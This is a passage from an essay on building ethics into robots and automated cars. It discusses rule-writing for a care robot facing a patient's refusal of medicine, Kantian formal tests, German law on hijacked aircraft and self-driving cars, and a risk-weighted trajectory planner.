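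The threshold matters more when other people are at risk. To protect the public, the theory allows others to infringe a right through quarantine or the compulsory reporting of certain infectious diseases. A patient who refuses treatment for a dangerous infection may therefore have to accept restrictions that nobody could impose on a patient who refuses a dose meant only for comfort.

A programmer would still have trouble building the theory into a robot, because it leaves some of the weighing of competing principles to judgment. DeGrazia and Millum write that a theory has less explanatory power if it relies on people to weigh principles intuitively than if it states how to balance them. They can reply that a precise rule is no improvement if it gives the wrong answers, but a robot needs some rule before it begins caring for a patient.

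### Rules with exceptions

The SLEEC process is a way to write such rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Designers begin with general principles, including Ross's duties, and find something the robot can act on for each one. For example, asking for consent can stand in for respecting autonomy. They write a preliminary rule, consult users, carers, lawyers and others about what might go wrong, and add exceptions until nobody raises a new concern. A robot that helps people dress might have a rule to close the curtains first unless the user objects.

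Unlike the Andersons' program, this process lets people revise a principle or an earlier rule for reasons they can state. This brings it closer to reflective equilibrium, although the designers accept that some disagreements will remain. An exception can be ad hoc in DeGrazia and Millum's sense, so people need to test it on cases other than the one that prompted it.

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to a care robot whose user refuses medicine. They divide medicines into critical ones, such as insulin, and non-critical ones, such as vitamins, and arrive at four rules of the form "when A then B unless C".

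| Medicine | Circumstances | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Urgent | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| Critical | Less urgent | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Doesn't give the medicine, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls support and restarts the count |

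The comfort dose is not critical, so the robot respects the patient's refusal and tells nobody until she has refused ten times. Under the rules, the robot must give insulin even if she refuses it. The rules depend on how critical and urgent the medicine is and how often the patient has refused, but not on whether she is competent. The robot therefore responds in the same way to a diabetic who understands the danger and declines an injection as to one who is too confused to know what the needle is for. Townsend and colleagues recognise that real cases might require the robot to assess a user's emotional or cognitive state, and chose a simple example to illustrate the method.

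Translating the rules into code also changed them. The written rule gives a patient two hours' grace if the urgency is moderate or low. The coded rule applies the longer limit only when urgency is below medium, so at medium urgency the robot must give the medicine within one minute. Even at low urgency, the code requires the robot to act within two hours, so it may act at once, whereas the written rule requires it to wait. A patient could lose the time everyone had agreed she should have to change her mind or explain herself.

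Townsend and colleagues do not claim that these rules are morally correct. They want the people involved to choose the rules and the robot only to follow them, but they leave consulting those people to future work. At one point they include patients among those to consult, but in their closing discussion of the care robot they mention only medical professionals such as doctors, nurses and carers. Patients should take part, since the rule on critical medicines would permit the robot to override their refusals.

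### Robots that negotiate for their users

People could also set their own priorities and let their robots bargain over them. In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues describe two robots, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport. They reach a lift with room for only one wheelchair. Of the two passengers, Alice has an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Both have used an app to rate how much various considerations matter to them, such as looking after their own injuries or giving way to older people.

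Bob's robot first mentions his age. By Alice's grades, this is worth 2 and her own reasons for going first are worth 4. Her robot subtracts 4 from 2 and rejects the offer because the result, −2, is not positive. It replies that Alice is injured. Bob's robot rejects this and adds that his flight is about to board. Alice cares strongly about giving way in an emergency, and this together with Bob's age outweighs her claim, so her robot lets him go first. If the robots cannot agree, they fall back on a rule such as first come, first served.

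Memon and colleagues ran the system on real robots. The robots agreed in more than 73% of scenarios and negotiated for an average of 0.67 seconds. This shows that the procedure is practical, but an agreement between robots is weak evidence that the outcome was fair to their users. Alice, for example, loses her place because she is considerate. If she had given low grades to everyone else's needs, her robot would have rejected Bob's offers, so the system tends to reward selfish settings.

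This may be acceptable for a lift, because neither passenger has a prior right to go first and the loser only has to wait. A patient's body is not a shared resource like a lift, so her carers should not be able to override her refusal of an injection by outbidding her.

Memon and colleagues allow for such limits by distinguishing hard ethics, the rules that authorities set for everyone, from soft ethics, the preferences of individuals and groups. Their robots must comply with hard ethics and can negotiate only over soft ethics, where moral preferences are treated as soft constraints and not as vetoes. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) develop this distinction into a research agenda in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* and define hard ethics as the non-negotiable demands of law, regulation and safety.

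This protects a right to refuse only if someone has classified that right as hard. Autili and colleagues list the balance between individual autonomy and collective benefit among the soft matters. In their example of an environmental monitoring drone, the privacy of nearby residents is also open to trade-offs. In the medicine case, a designer could even reverse the usual order by treating the insulin as a safety requirement and the refusal as a preference. The robot would then negotiate when to give the injection, but not whether to give it.

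### Can a right to refuse be one weight among others?

Hooker and Kim argue that giving autonomy a score cannot protect it. They imagine a company that could boost its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If 10,000 shareholders would each gain one point, her autonomy must count for at least 10,001 points to outweigh their gain. With only one shareholder, 2 points would be enough. Yet the wrong done to the manager does not seem to depend on the number of shareholders.

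The example leaves out the harm of prison and the wrong of lying, which the Andersons could score separately. This would raise the number of shareholders needed to justify the plan, but if the scores are simply added, some number would still be enough. The objection is weaker against the rule that the Andersons' system learned, because that rule does not add up scores. It makes any challenge to the patient's decision depend on whether that decision is fully autonomous.

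Adding scores together also causes problems when a patient refuses medicine. Suppose a robot scores overriding a refusal at −2, and scores the patient's comfort, her daughter's peace of mind, and the time a nurse saves by not coming back at 1 point each. The benefits total 3 points, so the robot gives her the medicine against her will. Raising the penalty to 5 would protect her only until three more people each stood to gain a point.

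Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that we often cannot find the moral status of an act by adding up separate contributions from each factor. A patient's competence seems to work this way. It changes whether her own comfort counts as a reason for overriding her at all, rather than just adding points in favour of leaving her alone. A designer could represent this by checking her competence before weighing any benefits.

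That check should apply to giving her medicine against her will, but lesser intrusions may not need it. Another reminder an hour later is a small intrusion, and the robot could reasonably weigh the annoyance against the benefit. Notifying the overseer is harder to classify. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a reason to think that it violates autonomy, and found only expert opinion. Hooker and Kim think it does not, because it doesn't stop the patient from doing anything she planned to do. It could violate her autonomy if the overseer then took away privileges she meant to use, unless she had agreed to this arrangement when she entered the institution. For that agreement to count, they require that she understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative.

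Their account of consent is useful, but their view of autonomy seems too narrow. A patient may have a claim to keep her decision private even if nobody who learns of it will stop her from doing anything. The strength of that claim probably depends on who receives the message. A nurse who already manages her medicines has a better reason to know than her daughter.

The robot will often need to tell someone that the patient has refused her medicine, because it cannot judge whether she is competent to refuse. If only her comfort is at stake, it can accept her answer and ask again later. If she has refused insulin, it should call a person who can find out whether she understands the danger, and it should not give the injection while it waits.

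## Deriving constraints from Kant

Hooker and Kim want to derive a robot's constraints from what it takes to act consistently for reasons, so that designers need not collect ethicists' verdicts. They draw on Immanuel Kant, whose categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) turn this idea into tests for a machine's rules. The tests apply to the human programmer's reasoning, because Hooker and Kim do not regard present machines as agents with duties of their own.

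### The generalization test

Kim and colleagues evaluate action plans. An action plan consists of an act and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it, which they write as

C(a) ⇒ A(a)

where a is the agent, C the reasons and A the act. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with taking it. If these reasons justify the theft for her, they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply, because the validity of reasoning does not depend on who does it. Her plan is therefore acceptable only if

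◇ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ means "a can rationally believe that" and P means "it is physically possible that". The agent a must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt her plan while her own reasons still held and she acted on them. Stealing a watch from a shop fails this test because the shop would lock up its watches if everyone stole them, and she could no longer get away with it.

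A rule for an automated ambulance can fail in the same way. If every ambulance used its siren whenever that would save time, emergency or not, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time.

### The autonomy test

The second test concerns plans that interfere with other people's. Suppose agent a has reasons C₁ for act A₁, and agent b has reasons C₂ for act A₂. The two plans are consistent if

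◇ P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□ P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

where □ means "rationality requires a to believe that". Agent a must be able to believe either that both acts could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. Murder, enslavement and serious injury fail the test because they interfere with so many of the victim's plans.

The condition about reasons allows some uses of force. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road to catch a bus, provided no cars are coming. She steps out without noticing a car, and a passer-by drags her back. She can't cross and be dragged back at the same time, but her plan applies only when no car is coming and his applies only when one is. He has therefore not violated her autonomy.

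Kim and colleagues also apply the test to a driver, or the designer of an automated car, when a pedestrian runs into the road and another car is following closely. Braking might cause a rear-end collision, but failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. The designer can rationally believe that braking is compatible with the plans of the person in the other car, since the collision might not happen, but not that failing to brake is compatible with all the pedestrian's plans. The car should therefore brake.

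This seems right, but the test depends only on whether a crash is avoidable, not on how likely it is. Kim and colleagues accept that braking passes even if it probably won't avoid a crash. By the same reasoning, if the pedestrian had a 1% chance of jumping clear, failing to brake would also pass. If braking and not braking were both certain to injure someone, both plans would fail and the designer would have no permitted option.

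In the hospital robot example, shoving the bystander is certain to injure him, so the shove fails the test if the injury would interfere with his plans. The detour passes whether the patient's risk of death is 0.4 or 0.9, because the patient might survive. The test therefore gives the same results as the ban that the hospital committee abandoned. It would permit the shove if the bystander planned to stand there only when no emergency robot needed to pass, but the designers would need evidence of that plan.

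### Utility and observed facts

Utility matters only among the plans that pass both tests. The agent must be able to believe that her act produces at least as much expected utility as any permitted alternative:

◇ ∀A′ (E(C(a), A′(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), A′(a)))

The function u gives the expected utility of an act in the circumstances, and E restricts the comparison to available acts that pass the other tests. In the braking case, only one act passes, so no comparison is needed.

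Kim and colleagues use the example of a car joining a busy road without waiting for a gap. Drivers in some places expect this and make room, but elsewhere it is dangerous because nobody expects it. Designers can find out what local drivers consider acceptable and use the answer to estimate which policy has the higher utility. They can also ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

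These facts help determine whether a plan meets a condition, but they cannot supply the condition. Even if most people stole, or approved of stealing, it would not follow that stealing was right. Kim and colleagues use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for inferring what people ought to do solely from facts about what they do or think. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people, so whether it behaved well depended on whom its designers chose for it to copy.

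The measure of utility is less well supported than the tests. Kim and colleagues suggest happiness as an example of something with ultimate value, and they add up everyone's utility. They acknowledge that one could argue for helping the worst-off person instead, but they use the total because it seems close enough for many practical purposes. Neither observation nor the generalization test establishes that the total is the right measure.

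### How narrowly to describe a reason

Hooker and Kim require an action plan to state the most general reasons that still describe the agent's reasoning truthfully. For example, an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with her boss might use the siren to get through traffic. If her reason is that she is late for this particular meeting, the plan passes the generalization test, because ambulance drivers are so rarely in this position that the city would not crack down. Hooker and Kim argue that this is probably not her real reason. If she would also use the siren when late to collect her children, her reason is that it is important to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails the test.

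This is a good reply to someone who disguises her reasons, but not to a driver who really would misuse the siren only for her boss. It is also hard to enforce for machines, because the code contains the conditions for using the siren but not the designer's reasons for choosing them. An inspector would have to rely on the designer's account of those reasons.

The underlying worry is that people can specify their principles so that they pass a universal-law test. Singh (2022) calls this the tailoring objection in *Automated Kantian Ethics*. Singh automated such a test and found that it was inconsistent unless it was limited to well-formed principles. This limit excludes principles that could not describe any action, but a well-formed principle can still be suspiciously narrow.

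Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves out circumstances, so a principle contains only an act and a purpose, such as making a false promise to get money for travel. Olson's logic replaces the particular people with variables and checks whether the act could still achieve its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. Lenders would stop believing such promises, so the plan would fail.

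Olson uses proofs rather than experiments to show that the logic also forbids both murdering a rival for a job and never helping anyone. It permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, because surgery would still work if everyone with that purpose did it. A designer would therefore not need to write a rule against harm with an exception for surgery.

The proof against murder depends on the killer's purpose. Someone who kills to get a job wants to hold it securely, which she could not do if other applicants killed for it too. If a killer wants only revenge, no contradiction follows unless the designer adds an assumption, for instance that somebody wants the killer dead.

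Leaving out circumstances would also stop an ambulance driver from using a siren to arrive sooner, even in an emergency, because sirens would stop working if everyone who wanted to arrive sooner used one. A designer could change the purpose to getting a dying patient to hospital. But then the driver could name "reaching my boss's meeting" as her purpose, so the tailoring would have moved from the circumstances to the purpose. Olson acknowledges a similar problem with acts, since a murder described as destroying a collection of cells might pass the test, and accepts that choosing the right description may still require moral judgment.

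Another of Kant's formulas requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) implements a version in which an action's goal must include everyone the action affects. Olson objects that this relies on an informal and subjective notion of affecting someone. A designer would have to decide, for example, whether a siren that wakes a neighbour affects him.

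### Rightful machines

*Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) starts from Kant's theory of justice, which Kant called right. An action is right in this sense if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. The state may enforce duties of right, which concern only outward conduct, but it cannot enforce duties of virtue, because they require people to act from the proper motives. Someone who keeps a contract only because she fears a lawsuit still fulfils her duty of right, and a machine without motives could do so too.

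Wright argues that designers should build "rightful machines", which follow duties of right and do not impose anyone's ethical ideals. The rights and duties in the law they follow must be consistent with one another, and everyone must be able to consent to that law. Kant's example of a law that not everyone could consent to is one that gives a class of people the hereditary privilege of ruling.

Duties of right take priority over ethical duties. In the footbridge case, the large man has a legal right not to be killed, while the onlooker's duty to save the five is only ethical, so the onlooker must not push him. The driver of a trolley, however, already has a legal duty to drive safely. She breaches a strict duty to each of the five if she stays on course, or to the person on the side track if she turns. Wright finds the case of the bystander at the lever ambiguous because it is unclear whether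 controlling the trolley gives the bystander the driver's duty.

Kant held that strict duties cannot conflict, but ordinary laws sometimes do. Wright describes a law that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and another that forbids them to stop in front of military bases. If an agency puts a stop sign in front of a base, drivers cannot obey both. Wright therefore treats consistency as a requirement of justice that lawmakers must meet. Nobody could consent to a system that punished them whatever they did, so a legislature, court or other public authority has to revise the duties until they are consistent.

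Different authorities may revise them differently. Wright imagines five people illegally crossing a highway in front of a self-driving car that can avoid them only by hitting a motorcyclist. If the law makes manufacturers pay for every death regardless of fault, they would program the car to hit the motorcyclist. If the law denies compensation for negligent victims, they would program the car to stay on course and kill the five. Wright considers both laws legitimate.

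But these laws determine who is compensated after a death, not whom a car may hit. The manufacturer makes that choice by minimising its own costs, so it is a maximiser whose utility is money. To define the rights of the pedestrians and the motorcyclist, a legislature would have to address the choice directly.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

Classical logic handles conflicting duties badly. If a robot must stop and must not stop, standard rules for obligations imply that it must stop and not stop. Since anything follows from a contradiction, they also imply that it must do everything. Wright avoids this with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, we can conclude that Tweety flies if we know that Tweety is a bird and that birds normally fly. We withdraw this conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly.

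Wright uses answer set programming, which lists the stable and consistent sets of conclusions that a program's rules and facts support. Suppose killers should be punished, minors should not, and a minor has killed someone. If each rule holds unless an exception applies, the program produces one answer set in which the minor should be punished and another in which she should not. A court can then add an exception to one of the rules, which leaves a single answer set.

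Wright thinks programmers should not make this choice themselves, even by always preferring the more specific rule. Suppose killers should be punished but soldiers, who also kill, should not be. Preferring the rule about soldiers would excuse a soldier whose killings were war crimes.

Wright's program for the footbridge produces one answer set, which forbids the push. The program for the trolley driver produces three:

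| Answer set | Turning the trolley | Staying on course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted as a necessity | Forbidden |
| 3 | No ruling | Forbidden |

The program does not represent the dilemma fully. No rule states that the driver must either turn or stay on course, so the program accepts the first answer set as consistent even though that set permits neither. None of the sets permits staying on course, because the program allows exceptions only for turning. Yet Wright accepts the equivalent outcome when the car kills the five pedestrians. A programmer could correct both faults, but a court choosing among these three sets might not notice that an option was missing. Wright makes a similar criticism of an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, arguing that their encoding of the trolley cases determined the results in advance.

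Wright's thesis and *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, a shorter paper with the same argument, suggest that logics of belief revision might work better. These logics specify how to add, remove and change statements while keeping the set consistent. A non-monotonic program can keep two conflicting rules and rank one above the other. With belief revision, the lawmakers instead rewrite the rule, so anyone who reads it can see the exception.

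A car may also face a conflict before any authority has resolved it. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* concludes that one may then legally choose either option. Wright's thesis rejects this, because nobody has a right to decide alone who will die unless the law grants that discretion. The thesis suggests that a separate ethical system might guide a machine when the law is unresolved, which would bring disputed ethical judgments back into the hardest cases.

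### Revision by public authority

Wright's method resembles reflective equilibrium because a difficult case can lead people to revise a rule. The methods differ in what they hold fixed and who may revise the rule.

| Method | What can change | What is fixed | Who revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide reflective equilibrium | Principles, verdicts and background theories | Nothing in advance | Anyone thinking the question through |
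| Kim and colleagues' tests | Action plans and beliefs about the facts | The tests | The designer |
| Rightful machines | Particular legal rights and duties | Equal freedom, consistency and possible consent | Public authorities |

In reflective equilibrium, a confident verdict about a case can be enough reason to change a principle. Under Wright's theory, the reason to change one is a conflict between enforceable duties, and individuals may not replace a legitimate law with their own ethical judgment. If a law is consistent and everyone could consent to it, widespread dislike of its results would not show that it is unjust.

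This would limit what the hospital committee could do. If the hospital has a legal duty of care to its patient, as parents have to their children, the corridor case may involve two strict duties. The committee could recommend a threshold for shoving people, but only a court or legislature could adopt it. One advantage is that two hospitals in the same state could not give bystanders different rights just because their committees disagreed.

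Wright holds that reason rules out some resolutions of a true dilemma but does not decisively support any one of the rest, so legislators would still need some way to choose among them. They could use reflective equilibrium to compare them, and Wright's theory would then determine whose conclusion had authority. But they could not use this method to reconsider equal freedom, which the theory treats as settled.

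### The return of moral judgment

Hooker and Kim claim that their method removes any reliance on moral intuitions and leaves people to judge only matters of fact. Their argument for the autonomy test is one reason this seems too strong. They argue that someone who overrides another person for certain reasons must accept that others may override her for the same reasons. They consider this contradictory, because she would be deciding not to do what she decides to do. But a person can consistently support a quarantine law that would confine her if she became infectious. Hooker and Kim could reply that she has consented to being confined, but the law would also confine people who had never accepted it, and deciding whether it wrongs them requires a moral judgment.

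Wright's condition of possible consent requires judgment too. Wright argues that nobody can consent to being coercively killed to save others, since a killing with consent would not be coercive. This rules out pushing the man off the footbridge. But a law requiring drivers to turn the trolley would also lead to someone's death without asking him, and Wright allows a legislature to pass such a law. A defender could answer that the driver breaches a strict duty whatever she does, while the onlooker on the footbridge can avoid breaching any. That difference may well matter, but consistency alone does not show that it justifies killing the person on the side track.

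A more modest defence of both designs is that they make some judgments easier to challenge. If a designer gives a reason for her rule, critics can ask whether she would apply the rule in other cases where the same reason holds. They have little to examine if an ethicist simply reports that a robot should not notify a nurse.

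## Automated cars and the ban on trading lives

German constitutional law has a rule similar to Kant's ban on treating people merely as means. Judges applied it to hijacked aircraft. A government commission and the German parliament later had to decide how it applies to automated cars.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Germany to pass the Aviation Security Act, which allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

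The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared this provision void for two reasons. The federal government had no power to use military weapons in this kind of emergency, and the provision violated the right to life, read together with human dignity, by allowing the state to kill innocent people on board. Passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. In the Court's view, a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation.

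The Court rejected all the defences of the provision that it considered. It called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". It answered the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway by saying that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that officials on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

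Human dignity does not stop the state from shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, who created the danger and can end it by turning away. The Court did not decide whether someone who shot down a passenger plane anyway would be guilty of a crime.

According to the Court, the passengers would be killed "as a means to save others". Under the deletion test of Lindner and colleagues, however, the deaths are a side effect, because people on the ground would be just as safe if the passengers somehow survived the crash. The Court's constraint is therefore broader than the ban on harmful means in double effect. It stops the state from authorising the deliberate killing of trapped, innocent people even if their deaths contribute nothing to the rescue.

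### May a car be programmed to injure fewer people?

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 forbids choosing between victims based on age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

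A car programmed to injure as few people as possible seems to violate the ban on offsetting. The commission answers that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the program. If the program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

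Suppose a car with failed brakes will kill five people if it stays on course and one if it turns. If each of the six is equally likely to be in any position, each has a five in six chance of dying under a program that keeps the car on course, and a one in six chance under a program that turns it. All six have reason to prefer the second program. But if one of them always rides a motorcycle alone while the others walk together, turning raises the motorcyclist's risk from zero to certainty. The commission's argument gives the motorcyclist no reason to accept that program. In real traffic, people know roughly how they travel, so few programs will reduce everyone's risk equally.

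The commission does not apply the argument to emergencies, and it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It allows that the answer may be different when several lives are already in immediate danger and all that matters is saving as many as possible. The members could not agree on this point and recommended further study.

Their distinction between programming a car and shooting down a plane is also less clear than it looks. The Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, passed before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Most passengers also spend time in buildings that a plane could hit, so the rule could have protected them too. If not knowing the victims were enough to justify a rule, it would have helped to justify the Act. A more important difference may be that the Act authorised an order almost certain to kill particular people, whereas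 most of a car's choices change small probabilities of harm. This difference supports programming cars to reduce risk in ordinary driving more than it supports programming them for crashes in which they can detect whom they are about to hit.

Rule 8 states that engineers cannot program responses to genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court can later consider the circumstances and find the driver not culpable. The commission doubts that anyone can turn such judgments into general instructions in advance. Still, the software has to do something, even if it only brakes in a straight line. The commission advises keeping cars out of dilemmas through defensive driving, better sensors and brakes, and limits on where the cars operate.

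Even the priority of people over property caused difficulty, because damage to property might hurt people later. The commission points out that damage to a road tanker could spill oil and damage to a power grid could cut off a whole city. It kept the simple rule without exceptions for a consequentialist reason, which is that engineers can implement it and it promises to prevent the most harm in most cases.

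### The German statute of 2021

Germany passed its act on autonomous driving in July 2021. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas while a person, the technical supervisor, can switch them off remotely. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), the car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm. If every option harms some legally protected interest, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weight lives by personal characteristics.

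The act does not mention offsetting. The table compares it with the ruling and the report, whose rules are recommendations and not law.

| | Forbids | Permits or requires | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling of 2006 | Authorising the military to shoot down a plane with innocent people on board | Dignity permits force against unmanned aircraft or attackers alone | Criminal liability of someone who does it anyway |
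| Report of 2017 | Choosing victims by personal features; offsetting victims | Requires damage to property before injury; may permit general programming that reduces injuries | Whether to save the most lives when all are already in danger |
| Act of 2021 | Weighting lives by personal characteristics | Requires priority for human life | Whether numbers count; whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic |

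Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the act follows the Court and the commission on whether the number of lives at stake may count, but they want the state to make this explicit. They argue that car companies lack the moral legitimacy to settle the question and that doing so would be unconstitutional.

In June 2022, the transport ministry followed with an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which sets detailed rules for approving and operating these vehicles. An act of 12 May 2026 amended it, so German regulation in this field is still changing.

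### Constraints and costs in vehicle control

A car's motion planner chooses a trajectory, which specifies where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds. Engineers usually give the planner a cost function J and a set of constraints. It looks for the trajectory u that minimises J(u) among those that satisfy every constraint.

In 2017, Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues used this structure to build ethics into vehicle control, treating some rules as constraints and others as costs. Jones and Wray compared these two forms for a single rule, but a planner can also use both at once. Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. A designer could treat crossing the line as a cost and keeping a safe distance from cyclists as a constraint. The car could then cross the line to save time, but it could not save time by driving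 dangerously close to a cyclist.

A car that can no longer avoid a collision may have no permitted option, like the hospital robot that is rolling too fast to stop, but it still has to steer somewhere.

### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that sorts possible trajectories into four levels of validity. The planner generates many trajectories and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level. The planner then chooses the best-scoring trajectory from the highest level available, and repeats the process at each time step.

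Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

The probability p comes from a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. The harm H runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of a serious injury, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, who collide at an angle α, the change for A is

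Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 80 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The model also distinguishes people inside vehicles from unprotected pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age and gender, as the German rules require.

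For valid trajectories, the total cost adds risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car reaches its destination). The planner may therefore accept somewhat more risk to a cyclist in return for a faster journey, as long as the risk stays below the cap. Some trade of this kind is unavoidable, because a car that accepted no risk at all would never move. If no valid trajectory remains, the planner ignores comfort and mobility and considers only risk:

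J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight that someone has to choose. The four terms are:

| Term | What it measures | Formula for n people |
|---|---|---|
| J_B, Bayes | Average risk | Σ Rᵢ / n |
| J_E, equality | Average difference in risk between two people | Σ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / number of pairs |
| J_M, maximin | Worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | (largest H)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 |
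| J_R, responsibility | Risk to people who helped to cause the danger | Σ rᵢ Rᵢ, with 0 ≤ rᵢ < 1 |

The responsibility term reduces the weight of risks to people who break traffic rules, and gives every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because it endangers others. Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the planner should never seek to harm a responsible person for no benefit. But in their published formula, the Bayes term is an average while the responsibility term is a sum. If three people are present and one has a responsibility of 0.5, the Bayes term adds one third of that person's risk to the total that the planner minimizes, and the responsibility term subtracts one half of it. Raising that person's risk would then improve a trajectory's score on these two terms. Dividing the responsibility term, J_R, by the number of people as well would restore the intended result.

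A subtler problem is that giving weight to equality can favour a trajectory that puts some people in more danger and helps nobody. Suppose three people face risks of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04 on one trajectory, and 0.04 each on another. The average and equality terms add up to 0.04 for both trajectories if their weights are equal, so with a slightly higher weight on equality they favour the second. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

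### Two trajectories and three people

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist. On path A it stays close to the cyclist. On path B it keeps its speed and swings wide, which brings it nearer to a wall and a pedestrian. This example uses much higher probabilities than in normal traffic to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Person | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
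| Pedestrian | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| Cyclist | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| Total risk | 0.09 | 0.11 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path A and leaves the cyclist with most of the risk. A cap of 0.05 on each person's risk rules out path A, so the planner takes path B even though its total risk is higher. The cap works like a claim each person has against being put in too much danger for the benefit of others.

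If the cap is 0.03, neither path is valid, so the planner compares their risk costs. In this example, nobody is responsible for the danger and every weight is 1. With γ = 1, path A has a risk cost of 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.7 = 0.77 and path B has one of about 0.84, so the planner chooses A and the cyclist bears a risk of 0.07. The maximin term dominates because harms are much larger numbers than risks. With γ = 20, the maximin term is close to zero, and the risk costs are about 0.071 for path A and 0.055 for path B, so the planner chooses B.

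Equal weights therefore do not give the principles equal influence. In this case, the exponent γ determines who bears the greatest risk. The cap also stops protecting the cyclist once every path exceeds it for somebody, which is when the cyclist needs protection most. A designer who regards the cap as a right could tell the planner to minimize the largest excess over it before considering anything else. That rule chooses path B, where nobody's risk exceeds the 0.03 cap by more than 0.01.

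### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimises the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. They weighted the ethical planner's principles equally and left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

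Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner significantly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists and increased the risk to the car's own occupants by a smaller amount. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants, since a collision hurts them more.

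In the simulated collisions, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) describes a later planner that builds on theirs and is meant to predict more accurately how other road users will move.

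The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, a planner that only minimises everyone's total risk. The selfish planner ignores people outside the car, so any planner that includes their risk should protect them better. The results therefore do not show whether equality, maximin or the cap added anything.

### Do crash dilemmas mislead?

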